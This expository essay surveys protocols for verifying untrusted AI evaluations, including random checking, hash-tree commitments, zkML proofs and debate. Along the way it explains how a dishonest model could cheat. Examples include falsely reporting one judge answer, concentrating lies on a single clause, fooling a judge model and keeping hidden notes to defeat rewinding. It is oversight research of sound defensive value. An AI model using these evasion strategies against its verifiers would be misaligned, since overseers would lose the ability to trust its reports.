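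Cryptographers often accept a weaker kind of soundness, which holds only against provers with limited computing power. They call a proof system with this weaker soundness an argument, and practical systems for checking long computations use them. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that weakening soundness this way does not avoid the problem in the random oracle model (ROM). Some *t*-step computations with a random oracle have no argument whose verifier makes only o(*t*) oracle queries, even if the verifier can run for longer than *t* steps and interact with the prover at length.

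The new difficulty in that proof is that the dishonest prover must be efficient. Barbara and colleagues solve it by having the dishonest prover run the honest prover's program and give it one wrong oracle answer. Cheating then takes no more computation than honest proving. In the contract example, an AI model that has identified clause 417 as bad would only have to falsely report that the lawyer approves of it and do everything else honestly.

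One kind of spot-check works with every oracle, but it is very weak. Chang and colleagues describe a verifier checking whether a computation leads from one state to another in, for example, 16,384 steps. The prover names the state halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one of the two halves must be false, whichever state the prover names. The verifier tosses a coin to choose a half and repeats the procedure. After 14 tosses a single step is left, and the verifier checks it, asking the oracle if necessary. The chance of catching a false claim may be only 1 in 16,384, which is no better than picking one step at random. Debate replaces the coin with a second prover, who has an incentive to choose the false half.

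### The relativisation heuristic

In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, drew a rule of thumb from these results. According to Chen and colleagues, the rule is that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team reasons that the verifiers are people, who are like oracles in that we can ask them questions but cannot write them out as circuits or evaluate them at points of a field. The rule favours debate because two competing provers can achieve with any oracle what a single prover can achieve only without one.

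The team admits that it has no exact definition of a result that fails to relativise. It would welcome an exception to its rule, since techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. It also acknowledges that the rule covers only cases where the verifier is something like a person, and that it is a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. Giving everyone the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition, but not the limits of what the AI models can work out for themselves.

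Chen and colleagues accept the aim but dispute that it requires a second prover. They construct single-prover systems for computations that tolerate some wrong answers and for oracles that are low-degree polynomials.

### Is a human judge like a random oracle?

Chiesa and Liu expected random oracles to be the hardest case because nobody can learn them, since even a million answers reveal nothing about the next. Their informal explanation is that if a verifier could learn how an oracle behaves from a few queries, it could replace the oracle with a program that imitates it, and the usual techniques might then apply. A lawyer's judgement is more predictable than a random oracle, because a lawyer who approves a clause will almost certainly approve it again with the party's name changed.

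A failed conjecture gives another reason to be careful with theorems about random oracles. In 1981 Bennett and Gill conjectured that whatever is true for almost all oracles is also true without an oracle. Interactive proofs are a counterexample, since IP and PSPACE are equal without an oracle but different for almost all oracles. Fortnow argues that a theorem about random oracles supports no conclusion about the world without oracles beyond what follows from the existence of one such oracle.

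The impossibility results rule out a guarantee that holds whatever a human judge answers, but a protocol might still work if it relies on some known regularity in the answers.

But regularity in the lawyer's answers helps only if it lets the verifier rule out some clauses as the only bad one. The argument about the contract assumed that, as far as the verifier knows, any clause could be the only bad one. It did not require the lawyer to answer at random. If 990 of the 1,000 clauses are standard ones that the lawyer is certain to approve, the assumption holds for only ten clauses, and the minimum falls from 333 questions to between three and four. If the lawyer is only very likely to approve the 990, a verifier that skips them has no protection against a prover who knows which of them the lawyer would reject.

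Chiesa and Liu also prove that their results hold if the oracle is only close to random, or if everyone knows a fixed, finite set of its answers in advance. An archive of past human rulings is therefore useful only if it helps to predict new ones. They also study two highly structured oracles, one built from algebraic groups and one from random low-degree polynomials. For both, some computations that start from a certificate still have no PCP that lets the verifier read much less than the certificate. For low-degree oracles, however, cryptographers have built short arguments that are sound against provers with limited computing power.

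Whether human judgement has enough of the right structure is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between contract clauses and arithmetic. A protocol that depends on such structure needs an explicit statement of this assumption, so that people can test it on real judges.

### A judge with known weights

Many evaluations use a language model as the judge. Its computation consists of additions, multiplications and a few other functions that a programmer can translate into equations. The model is therefore not a black box, and the techniques behind the PCP theorem apply again.

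Researchers call the resulting field zkML, for zero-knowledge machine learning. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a company runs a model whose weights it wants to keep secret. The company makes a commitment to the weights, a short message that fixes them in advance. It returns each response with a proof that the specified model produced it from the user's input. If the weights were public, a user with enough computing power could check a response by running the model again.

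These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkLLM was the first system to prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters, and that doing so took just under 15 minutes for a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that for Llama-2-7B, a model about half that size, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, which took 2.4 seconds to check and occupied 183 kilobytes.

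Another system in the survey, zkPyTorch, takes 150 seconds to prove each token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that speed, proving a one-token verdict for each of the 10,000 leaves in the prime-counting tree would take more than 17 days if the proofs ran one after another.

Memory is another constraint. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time. The proof for one part of a layer stays at 2,016 bytes as the layer's width grows from 64 to 512. But the attention part, which relates the words in a text to one another, already needs more than 128 gigabytes of memory at width 512.

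Checks can be much faster if the auditor accepts different assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI* also presents a protocol that reveals only the model's internal values along a path through the network. The protocol takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole computation and 12.4 milliseconds to verify it, but it relies on an assumption that is not standard in cryptography.

Even the strongest of these proofs shows only that the judge model gave a certain verdict. Suppose the prime-counting tree uses a judge model to mark each number, and the model wrongly marks 9,991 as prime. The prover can then produce a valid proof for a tree with the wrong total. Checking the proof would reveal whether a company had altered the verdict or secretly used a cheaper judge, but not whether the judge itself was mistaken. A prover who finds a text that fools the judge can therefore give a valid proof that the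 judge approved it.

The auditor still has to ask people to find out whether the judge model agrees with them. Measuring average agreement is not enough when every leaf matters, because a judge that matches human verdicts 99.9% of the time will be wrong on about ten leaves out of 10,000. Some judge models also look things up on the web, and each lookup is a new oracle call in the middle of the computation.

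### Models that prove their answers correct

A different approach is to prove that the answer itself is right. A model's accuracy is an average over many inputs, so it guarantees nothing about the particular input a user cares about. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by training "self-proving models". Such a model gives an answer, then tries to convince a fixed verification algorithm *V* that the answer is correct through an interactive proof. A well-trained model succeeds on most inputs, and *V* rejects a wrong answer to any input with high probability, whatever the model does.

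As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. Such a proof can be short. To confirm that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, a verifier only needs to check that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

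*V* does not need to trust the model because it checks the answer against the definition of a greatest common divisor. Chen and colleagues point out that the method is for computations that already have interactive proofs. A fair contract clause has no comparable definition for *V* to use. If *V* has to query a lawyer instead, each question is an oracle query, and *V* is subject to the same lower bounds as any other verifier.

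## When does random checking work on one model's evaluation tree?

A single bad clause makes a contract bad, so checking a contract can take hundreds of questions to the lawyer. Some other verdicts change only if many answers change. To make such a verdict wrong, a model has to falsify many answers, and a random sample will probably include at least one of them. Chen and colleagues use this fact to build protocols in which one untrusted model convinces a verifier who asks the judge only a few questions.

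### Conclusions that tolerate false answers

Suppose an evaluation asks the judge ℓ questions, and call the list of questions and answers its record. In the simplest case, the input determines all the questions in advance, as in the prime-counting tree. The evaluation is then ε-robust if changing up to εℓ of the answers never changes the conclusion. With 10,000 questions and ε = 5%, the conclusion must stay the same no matter which 500 answers are changed.

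The definition is harder to state when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, which country's law governs a contract may determine thousands of later questions. A model could falsify that one answer and do everything else honestly. Almost every entry would then differ from the true record, but a judge who checked the later entries would find nothing wrong, because each would correctly answer the question recorded with it. Counting the differences between the model's record and the true one would therefore greatly overstate the chance of catching the lie.

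Chen and colleagues therefore define closeness level by level. The questions at level 1 depend only on the input, those at level 2 may also depend on the answers at level 1, and so on. We start with the true record of level 1 and change some entries. We then work out the level-2 questions from the changed record, give them their true answers, and again change some entries. We continue in this way to the last level. The final record is ε-close to the true record if we make at most εℓ changes in total. The evaluation is ε-robust if every ε-close record leads to the true conclusion.

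By this measure, the record with the false answer about the governing law contains one change. An ε-robust conclusion must stay the same despite that answer and everything that follows from it.

Chen and colleagues require robustness for every input. A rule with a pass mark will find this hard to meet, since some inputs will fall just short of the mark. In follow-up work, Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input that the verifier is checking.

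### Commit, prove, then open

The main protocol works as follows:

1. The model carries out the whole evaluation and writes down the record. It then commits to the record with a hash tree. It hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one short value remains. It sends this value, the root, to the verifier.
2. The model proves that the record behind the root contains the questions that the evaluation really asks, and that the recorded answers lead to the claimed conclusion.
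3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. The model opens them by sending those entries and the hashes that connect each one to the root. With a million entries, each opening takes about 20 hashes.
4. The verifier puts the opened questions to the judge and rejects if any answer differs from the record.

For step 2, Chen and colleagues use a protocol that Kilian published in 1992, which relies on the PCP theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to the judge, but once the record contains the judge's answers, the rest of the evaluation follows written rules. They therefore use the protocol to check how the answers are combined and random sampling to check the answers themselves.

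If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers in any record that leads to it must be false. The chance that 2/ε random checks all miss them is at most *e*⁻², or about 14%, and more checks reduce it further. This assumes that the model cannot find two inputs with the same hash, so the guarantee holds only if the model's computing power is limited.

Without the commitment, the model could wait until the verifier reveals its chosen positions and then answer those questions truthfully. In the prime-counting tree, it could claim any total and still mark each requested number correctly. Asking for more positions would not help, because the answers would not have to come from a record that supports the claimed total.

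Without the proof in step 2, the model could commit to 10,000 correct answers and announce the wrong total, and every check would still pass. It could also fill the record with correct answers to easier questions than those in the evaluation, so the proof has to cover the questions as well as the arithmetic.

An auditor with a tree of only 10,000 leaves can do all this without cryptography. The model outputs the whole tree as a file before the auditor chooses which leaves to check. If the aggregators are written rules, an ordinary program can recompute the conclusion from the leaves. The hash tree and Kilian's protocol become useful when the tree is too big to send or recompute.

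The protocol also assumes that an honest model knows what the judge would say, but in practice the model would have to predict most of the answers. If it predicts 99% of them correctly, it will pass all 59 random checks only about 55% of the time, so the auditor would often reject an honest model. Allowing some mismatches solves this but requires more checks. With 250 checks and up to six mismatches allowed, the auditor accepts this honest model about 98% of the time and still rejects a record with 5% false answers about 96% of the time.

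### An amplification tree with 10,000 leaves

Suppose a model evaluates a 100-page design document by answering 100 questions about each page. A page passes if at least 90 of its answers are favourable, and the document passes if at least 90 pages do. In truth, 80 pages pass, and each of the other 20 has 30 favourable answers.

For the document to pass, the model must make ten more pages pass, and each of those pages takes 60 false answers. That is 600 of the 10,000 answers, or 6%, so changing 5% of the answers cannot overturn the true verdict.

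If more than 5% of the answers are false, 59 random checks will find at least one false answer with probability at least 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The same 59 checks are enough whether the tree has a thousand leaves or a million, as long as a false conclusion still needs more than 5% false answers.

Larger trees often tolerate a smaller share of errors, though. In the example, the model had to change 60% of the answers on 10% of the pages, which multiplies to 6%. Each further level multiplies that share by another fraction.

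In a tree where every verdict is the majority of the three below it and all the true answers agree, the model can reverse the root only by reversing two of the three verdicts below it, two of the three below each of those, and so on down to the leaves. With nine levels of voting, it must reverse 512 of the 19,683 leaves, or 2.6%, and the auditor needs 114 checks. With 14 levels, it must reverse 0.34% of nearly 4.8 million leaves, and the auditor needs about 870 checks. Those checks still cover only a tiny fraction of the leaves, but their number grows with the tree.

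A close result also needs more checks. If each of the 20 failing pages had 85 favourable answers instead of 30, 50 false answers would be enough for the document to pass, and the auditor would need nearly 600 checks.

Because the auditor doesn't know the true answers, they can't tell in advance how close the result is. When all the questions are fixed beforehand, the auditor can look at the margin in the committed record instead. If changing any 5% of the recorded answers would leave the verdict the same, and no more than 5% of those answers are false, then the true answers give the same verdict. The auditor can therefore require the model to show a record with that much margin. This doesn't work if the answers determine later questions, because the record doesn't include the questions that other answers would have led to.

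The example also relied on written rules to combine the answers. In amplification, people combine them, so the answer at the root is itself a judgement. Changing that one answer changes the conclusion, however much redundancy there is lower in the tree, so such a tree is not ε-robust for any useful ε.

If the auditor always checked the root, the model could put the false answer one level lower. The person at the root could then combine the sub-answers correctly and still reach a false conclusion. For random checking to work, either the top of the tree must follow a written rule or the auditor must check the upper levels in full. The judgements below that must also tolerate some false sub-answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a way to choose checks according to how much each sub-answer matters.

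Random checking saves no work on conjunctive trees. In the contract with 1,000 clauses, one false answer can reverse the verdict, so the evaluation is robust only for ε below 1/1,000, and 1/ε is then more than the number of clauses. Chen and colleagues introduce their paper with a contract of this kind, but their protocol for robust evaluations does not cover it unless the label is replaced with a more tolerant one, such as an overall score.

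A judge can make conjunctive trees checkable by attaching a digital signature to each answer, as in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026). The model then proves that it holds a validly signed answer to every question and that these answers lead to the conclusion. To support a false conclusion, the model would have to forge a signature, even if only one answer were false.

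The lawyer must still read and sign all 1,000 clauses once, so signatures don't reduce the human work of producing a first label. They help later auditors, who don't have to ask the lawyer anything. They also suit judges that are easy to query, such as a database running on trusted hardware. In either case, the auditor must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret.

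### Trees too large to write out

A model can commit to a hash tree only after it has computed every entry. If an evaluation splits each question into ten subquestions, and does this for twelve levels, the tree has a trillion leaves. At a thousand answers a second, the model would take more than 30 years to produce the record. A model trained by amplification doesn't have to expand such a tree when it answers, so there may never be a record to commit to.

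Guan and colleagues have a way to fix the contents of a record in advance without writing it down. The verifier saves the model's internal state, asks for one entry, and restores the saved state before asking for the next. Each answer therefore depends only on the saved state and the verifier's current request, not on its other requests. This means the saved state fixes an answer for every position, even those the model has not yet worked out.

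Rewinding needs no assumptions about hash functions and is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI threatens cryptographic assumptions. But rewinding does assume that the model can't keep notes anywhere the verifier doesn't reset.

A test of the method used a small image classifier as the judge. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. Each evaluation took a majority vote of the classifier's answers about many different sets of six pixels from one image to decide whether the image showed a particular digit. Evaluations ranged from 256 to about 67 million questions. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 questions at every size and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

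Guan and colleagues tested under favourable conditions. They selected images for which at least an eighth of the answers could change without affecting the result, and for the typical image about 30% could. They also acknowledge that, for a simple majority, the verifier could have checked the result without the prover by sampling about as many answers. A prover is needed when the evaluation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and their test cases did neither.

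Rewinding saves storage because the model can produce a single leaf on demand. But the proof that a trillion leaves combine into the claimed conclusion depends on every leaf, so the model still has to compute all of them. Guan and colleagues describe a prover that uses little memory by rerunning the whole evaluation in each round, which takes even longer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pose the general problem as an open question in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They ask for a setting in which an honest prover always has an efficient strategy even though no record is short enough for a person to check.

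### Security without hash functions

Before the work on rewinding, Chen and colleagues built a protocol that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few places in a long text and will probably reject unless the text is close to one that supports the claim. This suits a robust evaluation, because if the conclusion is false, the true record is far from every record that would support that conclusion.

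But the verifier doesn't have the true record, so it has to request its chosen entries from the prover and then check them. The judge can confirm that an answer is right for its question, but the verifier must also confirm that the evaluation asks that question at that position. If the questions depend only on the input, this second check involves no human judgement, and a standard interactive proof is enough.

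If a level-2 question depends on level-1 answers, the verifier needs a second proof of proximity, for the level-1 record. That proof shows only that the question follows from some record close to the true one. Many such records may exist, and they may lead to different level-2 questions. The prover could choose whichever record suits the positions the verifier asks about, without having to commit to one.

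Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send a checksum for each level at the start. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, and no two records close to the same original have the same checksum. Each proof must also show that its records match the checksums. At most one record near the true one can match, so the prover has to stick to that record.

The verifier works backwards through the levels, checking first that the conclusion follows from the full record, then that the last level's questions follow from the levels before it, and so on down to level 1. For *d* levels, this takes about *d*/ε questions to the judge in total, ignoring logarithmic factors.

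This is because the allowance for errors shrinks from the first proof to the last. The first proof can tolerate a share ε of changed entries, but the last can tolerate only ε/*d*, so the checker must read *d* times as many places in it. With ten levels, the checker reads about 29 times as many places across all the proofs as in the first one alone. The hash-tree protocol needs only about 1/ε questions however many levels there are.

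The checksums also have to be long, because a more tolerant evaluation has more nearby records that the checksum must tell apart. At the length that Chen and colleagues suggest, the checksum for 10,000 questions at ε = 5% would be more than twice as long as the record, so the prover might as well send the record itself. For a record of that size, checksums save communication only when ε is below about 2%. Either way, the protocol saves the judge's time, which is usually the scarcer resource.

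### Can repeating the questions make a task robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on a handful of their answers isn't worth much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave turning this suggestion into a theory as an open problem.

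Repetition reduces honest mistakes when they are independent. If five people are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority answer is wrong less than 1% of the time.

A dishonest model, however, can concentrate its false answers on one question. Suppose five people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, giving 5,000 answers. To hide one bad clause, the model has to falsify three of the five answers about it, or 0.06% of the total. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those three, an auditor would need to check about 3,160 answers. Without the repetition, 950 checks would be enough, and asking one person about every clause would take 1,000.

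More repetition doesn't solve this. To lie about one clause, the model only needs to falsify just over half of that clause's repeats. For this to exceed 5% of all the answers, the repeats must make up about a tenth of the record. At most about ten clauses can have that large a share, so majority voting can't make a conjunction of 1,000 clauses robust at ε = 5%.

Honest mistakes may not be independent either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that breaking up a hard task can leave sub-questions that are still hard, and on which experts disagree. One example is how relevant a particular experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). The answer may affect every argument that cites the experiment, and uncertainty can be correlated across different pieces of research.

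If 2% of the questions in a tree of 10,000 leaves mislead everyone in the same way, the majority will get 200 questions wrong, however many people vote. Random checks won't reveal these errors, because the checker will make the same mistakes. Rephrasing a question helps if the wording caused the mistake, but not if people lack the knowledge to answer it.

Repetition therefore helps evaluations that already use many separate pieces of evidence. It makes each piece more reliable, and a few lies can't easily overturn a conclusion that rests on many pieces.

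### A judge who is a polynomial

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for evaluations that tolerate no errors. It queries the judge only once, but the judge must be a low-degree polynomial over a field, and the verifier must be able to obtain its value at any point.

As a small example, suppose that arithmetic is modulo 10,007 and the judge's answer to question *x* is *x*². The evaluation asks questions 3 and 5, whose true answers are 9 and 25. The prover encodes the questions in a polynomial *G* with *G*(1) = 3 and *G*(2) = 5, which gives *G*(*z*) = 2*z* + 1. It encodes the answers in *F*(*z*) = (2*z* + 1)², so *F*(*z*) is the judge's answer to question *G*(*z*) at every point *z*. It then commits to both polynomials and proves that the evaluation reaches its conclusion with these questions and answers.

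The verifier picks a random point, say 100. The prover opens *G*(100) = 201 and *F*(100) = 373, and the verifier asks the judge about 201. The judge also answers 373, because 201² = 40,401, which leaves a remainder of 373 when divided by 10,007.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the answer to question 5 is 26. It must then commit to a different polynomial in place of *F*, also of degree at most 2. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree on at most two points, so the judge's answer will reveal the false claim at 10,005 or more of the 10,007 points.

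With a million questions and a judge of degree 100, the two polynomials could agree on at most about 100 million points. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of picking one of those points is less than one in 10³⁰. Checking one random point would almost certainly expose a single false leaf among a million, which is what an auditor of a conjunctive tree would want. The guarantee holds against provers with limited computing power and depends on the difficulty of the short integer solution problem, which concerns grids of points called lattices.

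A low degree is easy to get, because the formula that extended the lawyer's four answers to a polynomial works for yes-or-no questions of any length and gives a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of bits in the question. Answering the verifier's one question is harder. It is almost certain to be a meaningless mixture of real questions, like the clause at the point (5, 8), and the lawyer would have to give the polynomial's exact value for that mixture. An honest prover has an even harder task, because it needs the judge's values at up to 100 million points to construct *F*.

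A database can meet these requirements because a trusted party that holds the whole table can compute the value at any point from its entries. The same calculation for a person may need that person's answer to every possible question, so a person can't meet them.

Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards judges that a simple machine-learning model can learn to imitate. An auditor could then put the single question to the imitation, which would test a million answers against it at once. The auditor would still need to ask the lawyer real questions to find where the imitation goes wrong.

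## Does it help if an opponent chooses which step to check?

A verifier who checks the 1,000-clause contract with one prover must ask the lawyer at least 333 questions on average. With a second AI model that is rewarded for showing that the contract is bad, the verifier asks at most one. If clause 417 is bad, the second model writes "417", and the verifier asks the lawyer about that clause. The contract fails if the lawyer disapproves and passes if the lawyer approves or the second model has no objection.

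The verifier doesn't have to trust the second model, because the lawyer's answer settles the dispute and an objection to a good clause achieves nothing. The argument for 333 questions no longer applies. It depended on the verifier receiving the same messages whether or not clause 417 was bad, but an opponent that has identified the clause as bad will send a different message.

A PCP spreads an error through the text so that a random search will find it. If an opponent does the searching, the text can keep its ordinary form, with the error in a single place. The verifier also needs no formula for the lawyer's judgement, because it only asks the lawyer about a real clause, so the method works with any oracle. Russell and Sundaram (1993) give the general result in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*. For every oracle, a judge who reads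 a whole debate can decide exactly the questions that a computer with the same oracle and a polynomial amount of memory can decide.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The original theory of debate gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed far more computation than any real model can do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, debater A claims that an evaluation ends in "yes", and debater B disputes this. Whichever of them is honest must be able to win with only slightly more computation than the evaluation itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must do much less work than either debater, so the debate is "doubly efficient", for the honest debater and for the judge.

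Their simplest protocol improves on the coin-tossing check that Chang and colleagues described. For an evaluation of 16,384 steps, A names the state halfway through, and B chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 14 rounds one step is left, which the judge checks. If A's claim is false, at least one half is false in each round, and an honest B can find it by running the evaluation. B therefore always catches the lie, while choosing the halves by coin toss would catch it with a probability of perhaps 1 in 16,384. If A's claim is true, A names the true state each time, and the last step is correct whichever halves B chooses.

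In this protocol, the judge asks at most one question about human judgement, but must also check that every state A names is in a valid form. An evaluation of 16,384 steps takes 14 rounds, so if each state is ten pages of working notes, the judge has to read 140 pages.

Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020, removes most of this reading. The judge and the debaters may question separate copies of either debater. The copies can't see one another's answers, so they can't adjust their own to match, much as rewinding forces a single prover to keep to one record. With a language model, making a separate copy can be as simple as deleting the earlier messages from the context before asking. The judge may also read only selected parts of the debate.

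The protocol then has three steps:

1. A writes out the whole evaluation, including the answers that A expects the judge to give.
2. B names one step that A got wrong, along with the earlier entries that this step uses.
3. The judge reads that step and those entries, and decides whether the step is correct.

If A's conclusion is false, an honest B can always find a suitable step to check. B runs the evaluation and looks for the first step where A's version differs. Everything before that step is right, so the step itself must be wrong. For example, if a false answer about the governing law has changed thousands of later questions, B points to that answer.

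The same protocol works when A has to find the solution as well as check it. For example, A might draft a contract and write a long argument that each clause has its intended effect. B then disputes a step of the argument. The guarantee holds if people could have checked the whole argument themselves, given enough time.

During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge's questions go to real people. The number of human judgements per debate therefore stays the same however long the evaluation is. Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose running the debate without a human and trusting A's output unless B objects.

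In the deterministic protocol, B loses whenever A's claim is true, whether or not B objects. Training therefore gives B no reason to stay silent, and B might learn to object every time. Someone would then have to check the objections, or the training would have to include a small penalty for unfounded ones.

### When the judge's answers vary

Two lawyers may disagree about a clause, and the same lawyer may answer differently on different days. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* represents such a judge as an oracle that answers yes to each question with some fixed probability. A now has to predict these probabilities.

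At each step, A states the probability of a yes. The debaters then draw the answer together. A copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. The answer is yes if the result is no larger than A's stated probability. For example, if A says 75% and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the fractional part is 0.43, so the answer is yes. The draw is fair as long as one of the two numbers is truly random, so a dishonest debater can't bias it.

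B may stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. For example, A might review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and claim that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a particular trial. If B disputes this, the judge asks many raters whether the trial has a clear flaw. A wins if the share who find one is close enough to three-quarters, and B wins otherwise. If B never objects, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

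Small errors in the probabilities could add up over a long evaluation even if each is too small to detect. The theorem therefore requires the evaluation to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that if no question's probability of a yes changes by more than δ, the probability that the whole evaluation ends in yes changes by at most *K*δ.

An evaluation that picks one of 10,000 questions at random and returns the answer has *K* = 1, because its result depends on the average of the probabilities. For the contract, *K* is at least 632. The contract is certain to pass if the lawyer is certain to approve each of the 1,000 clauses, but if the probability for each clause falls to 99.9%, the chance that all of them pass is only about 37%. A change of 0.1 percentage points per clause therefore moves the result by about 63 points.

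The number of answers the judge needs to settle a dispute depends on *K* but not on the length of the evaluation. The protocol sets *d* = 150*K* and asks the disputed question

*r* = 192 *d*² log 100

times, where the logarithm is natural. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and *r* is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. The number is so large because the judge has to measure a probability very precisely. A's figure fails if it differs from the measured share by 1/(4*d*), which is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. With 19.9 million answers, people could judge every leaf of a 10,000-leaf tree nearly 2,000 times.

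The published figure is larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same guarantee for this step with about 3.3 million answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also mention that their computer-checked version of the proof, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those.

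Even so, the number of answers needed grows with the square of *K*. For the contract, with *K* = 632, the published formula gives about 8 trillion answers, while the lawyer could have judged all the clauses with only 1,000. The method saves work only if *K* is small compared with the square root of the number of steps. In practice, this rules out conjunctive arguments when the judge's answers vary, although one question is enough if the judge always gives the same answer.

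The guarantee for a single debate is also modest. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Raising the probability of a correct verdict to 95% requires taking the majority result of about 65 debates, each of which may include a dispute.

### How much of the debate must the judge read?

The deterministic protocol's count of one question measures how often the judge has to exercise judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, measures how many bits the judge has to read. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits, of the question and debate combined, that a judge must read so that the honest debater can always win. The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power.

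Suppose that a circuit of *s* simple logic gates can solve the problem. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate. The other, Bob, names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, then the value of that gate and of its two inputs. The total is

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 20 + 3 = 23.

Twenty of those 23 bits are Bob's pointer, and only three belong to the disputed work. The pointer is an address, like a page number, and software can look it up for a human judge, so the logarithm in the formula is a poor measure of how much thinking the judge has to do. It also leaves out the effort of understanding a question. If the disputed step is whether a clause is fair, the judge has to read the clause. The paper lists the effect of such questions on the total as an open problem.

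The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. Twenty is about the base-2 logarithm of a million, but the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, which may be much larger than the input, so the number does depend on how hard the problem is. With a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits, which is still very few, so the practical conclusion still holds.

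In another version, nobody writes out all the gates. The debaters start at the output and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach a single bit of the question. The judge reads one choice for each level and then that bit. This takes few queries for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with *n*² gates in *n* levels it takes about *n*, compared with about 2 log₂ *n* for Bob's pointer.

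According to the paper's main theorem, the problems a judge can decide with O(log *n*) queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the question's length.

The paper proves one half of this by starting with an ordinary debate in which the judge reads everything and then works out a verdict. Alice adds a written account of the judge's computation, Bob points to a false gate in it, and the new judge only has to check that gate. The proof of the other half uses the fact that a judge who makes *a* log₂ *n* queries can reach fewer than *n*ᵃ different places across all possible answers. A table of polynomial length can therefore describe everything the judge might do, and this table serves as the hint.

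### Reading random places in a finished debate

Reading random parts of an ordinary debate transcript is a poor way to audit it. In the prime-counting example, the auditor should first read B's objection to 9,991. That objection would be one short message after A's 10,000 leaves, and a small random sample would probably miss both it and the false leaf.

Reading random parts of a debate can work if the debaters write in a special format. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who hears only a few random sound bites from a debate between two candidates. They prove that the voter can still tell with near certainty who won if the candidates agree to use such a format.

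In a probabilistically checkable debate system, two players take turns writing. Player 1 argues that a claim is true and Player 0 argues that it is false. The verifier tosses O(log *n*) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate. Player 1 can always win if the claim is true, and Player 0 can make the verifier reject a false claim with probability at least one half. Condon and colleagues show that such systems can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. By the PCP theorem, a verifier with the same limits on coins and bits but no opponent can decide exactly the problems in NP, so adding an opponent lets the verifier check a class of problems that complexity theorists believe is much larger.

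The construction uses a game in which the players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. Player 1 wants the formula to be true. An ordinary transcript records each move once, so a verifier who reads a few random moves learns almost nothing about the result. In the new format, each player keeps restating both sides' earlier moves while adding replies to new ones. If both players cooperate, the last two rounds contain a complete game, and the verifier can see who won.

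A player who is losing may stall or misreport what happened earlier. If the last two rounds don't contain a complete game, the verifier picks a random pair of consecutive earlier rounds and compares that pair with the last two rounds. Only a limited number of earlier pairs can hide a cheating Player 1, because each such pair has to bring the game closer to completion. For a game of ten moves played over 363 rounds, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2 × 9/360, or 5%.

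The verifier now reads at most four rounds, but each round is long. So that the verifier needs to read only a constant number of bits, the players write their moves in a code that combines low-degree polynomials with the Hadamard code. Player 1 then adds a final round of PCPs, one for each possible outcome of the verifier's coin tosses. Each PCP shows that a verifier who read the chosen rounds in full would have accepted, or that Player 0 encoded a move badly. The verifier checks the PCP for just one outcome, which includes checking whether Player 1 copied Player 0's moves correctly.

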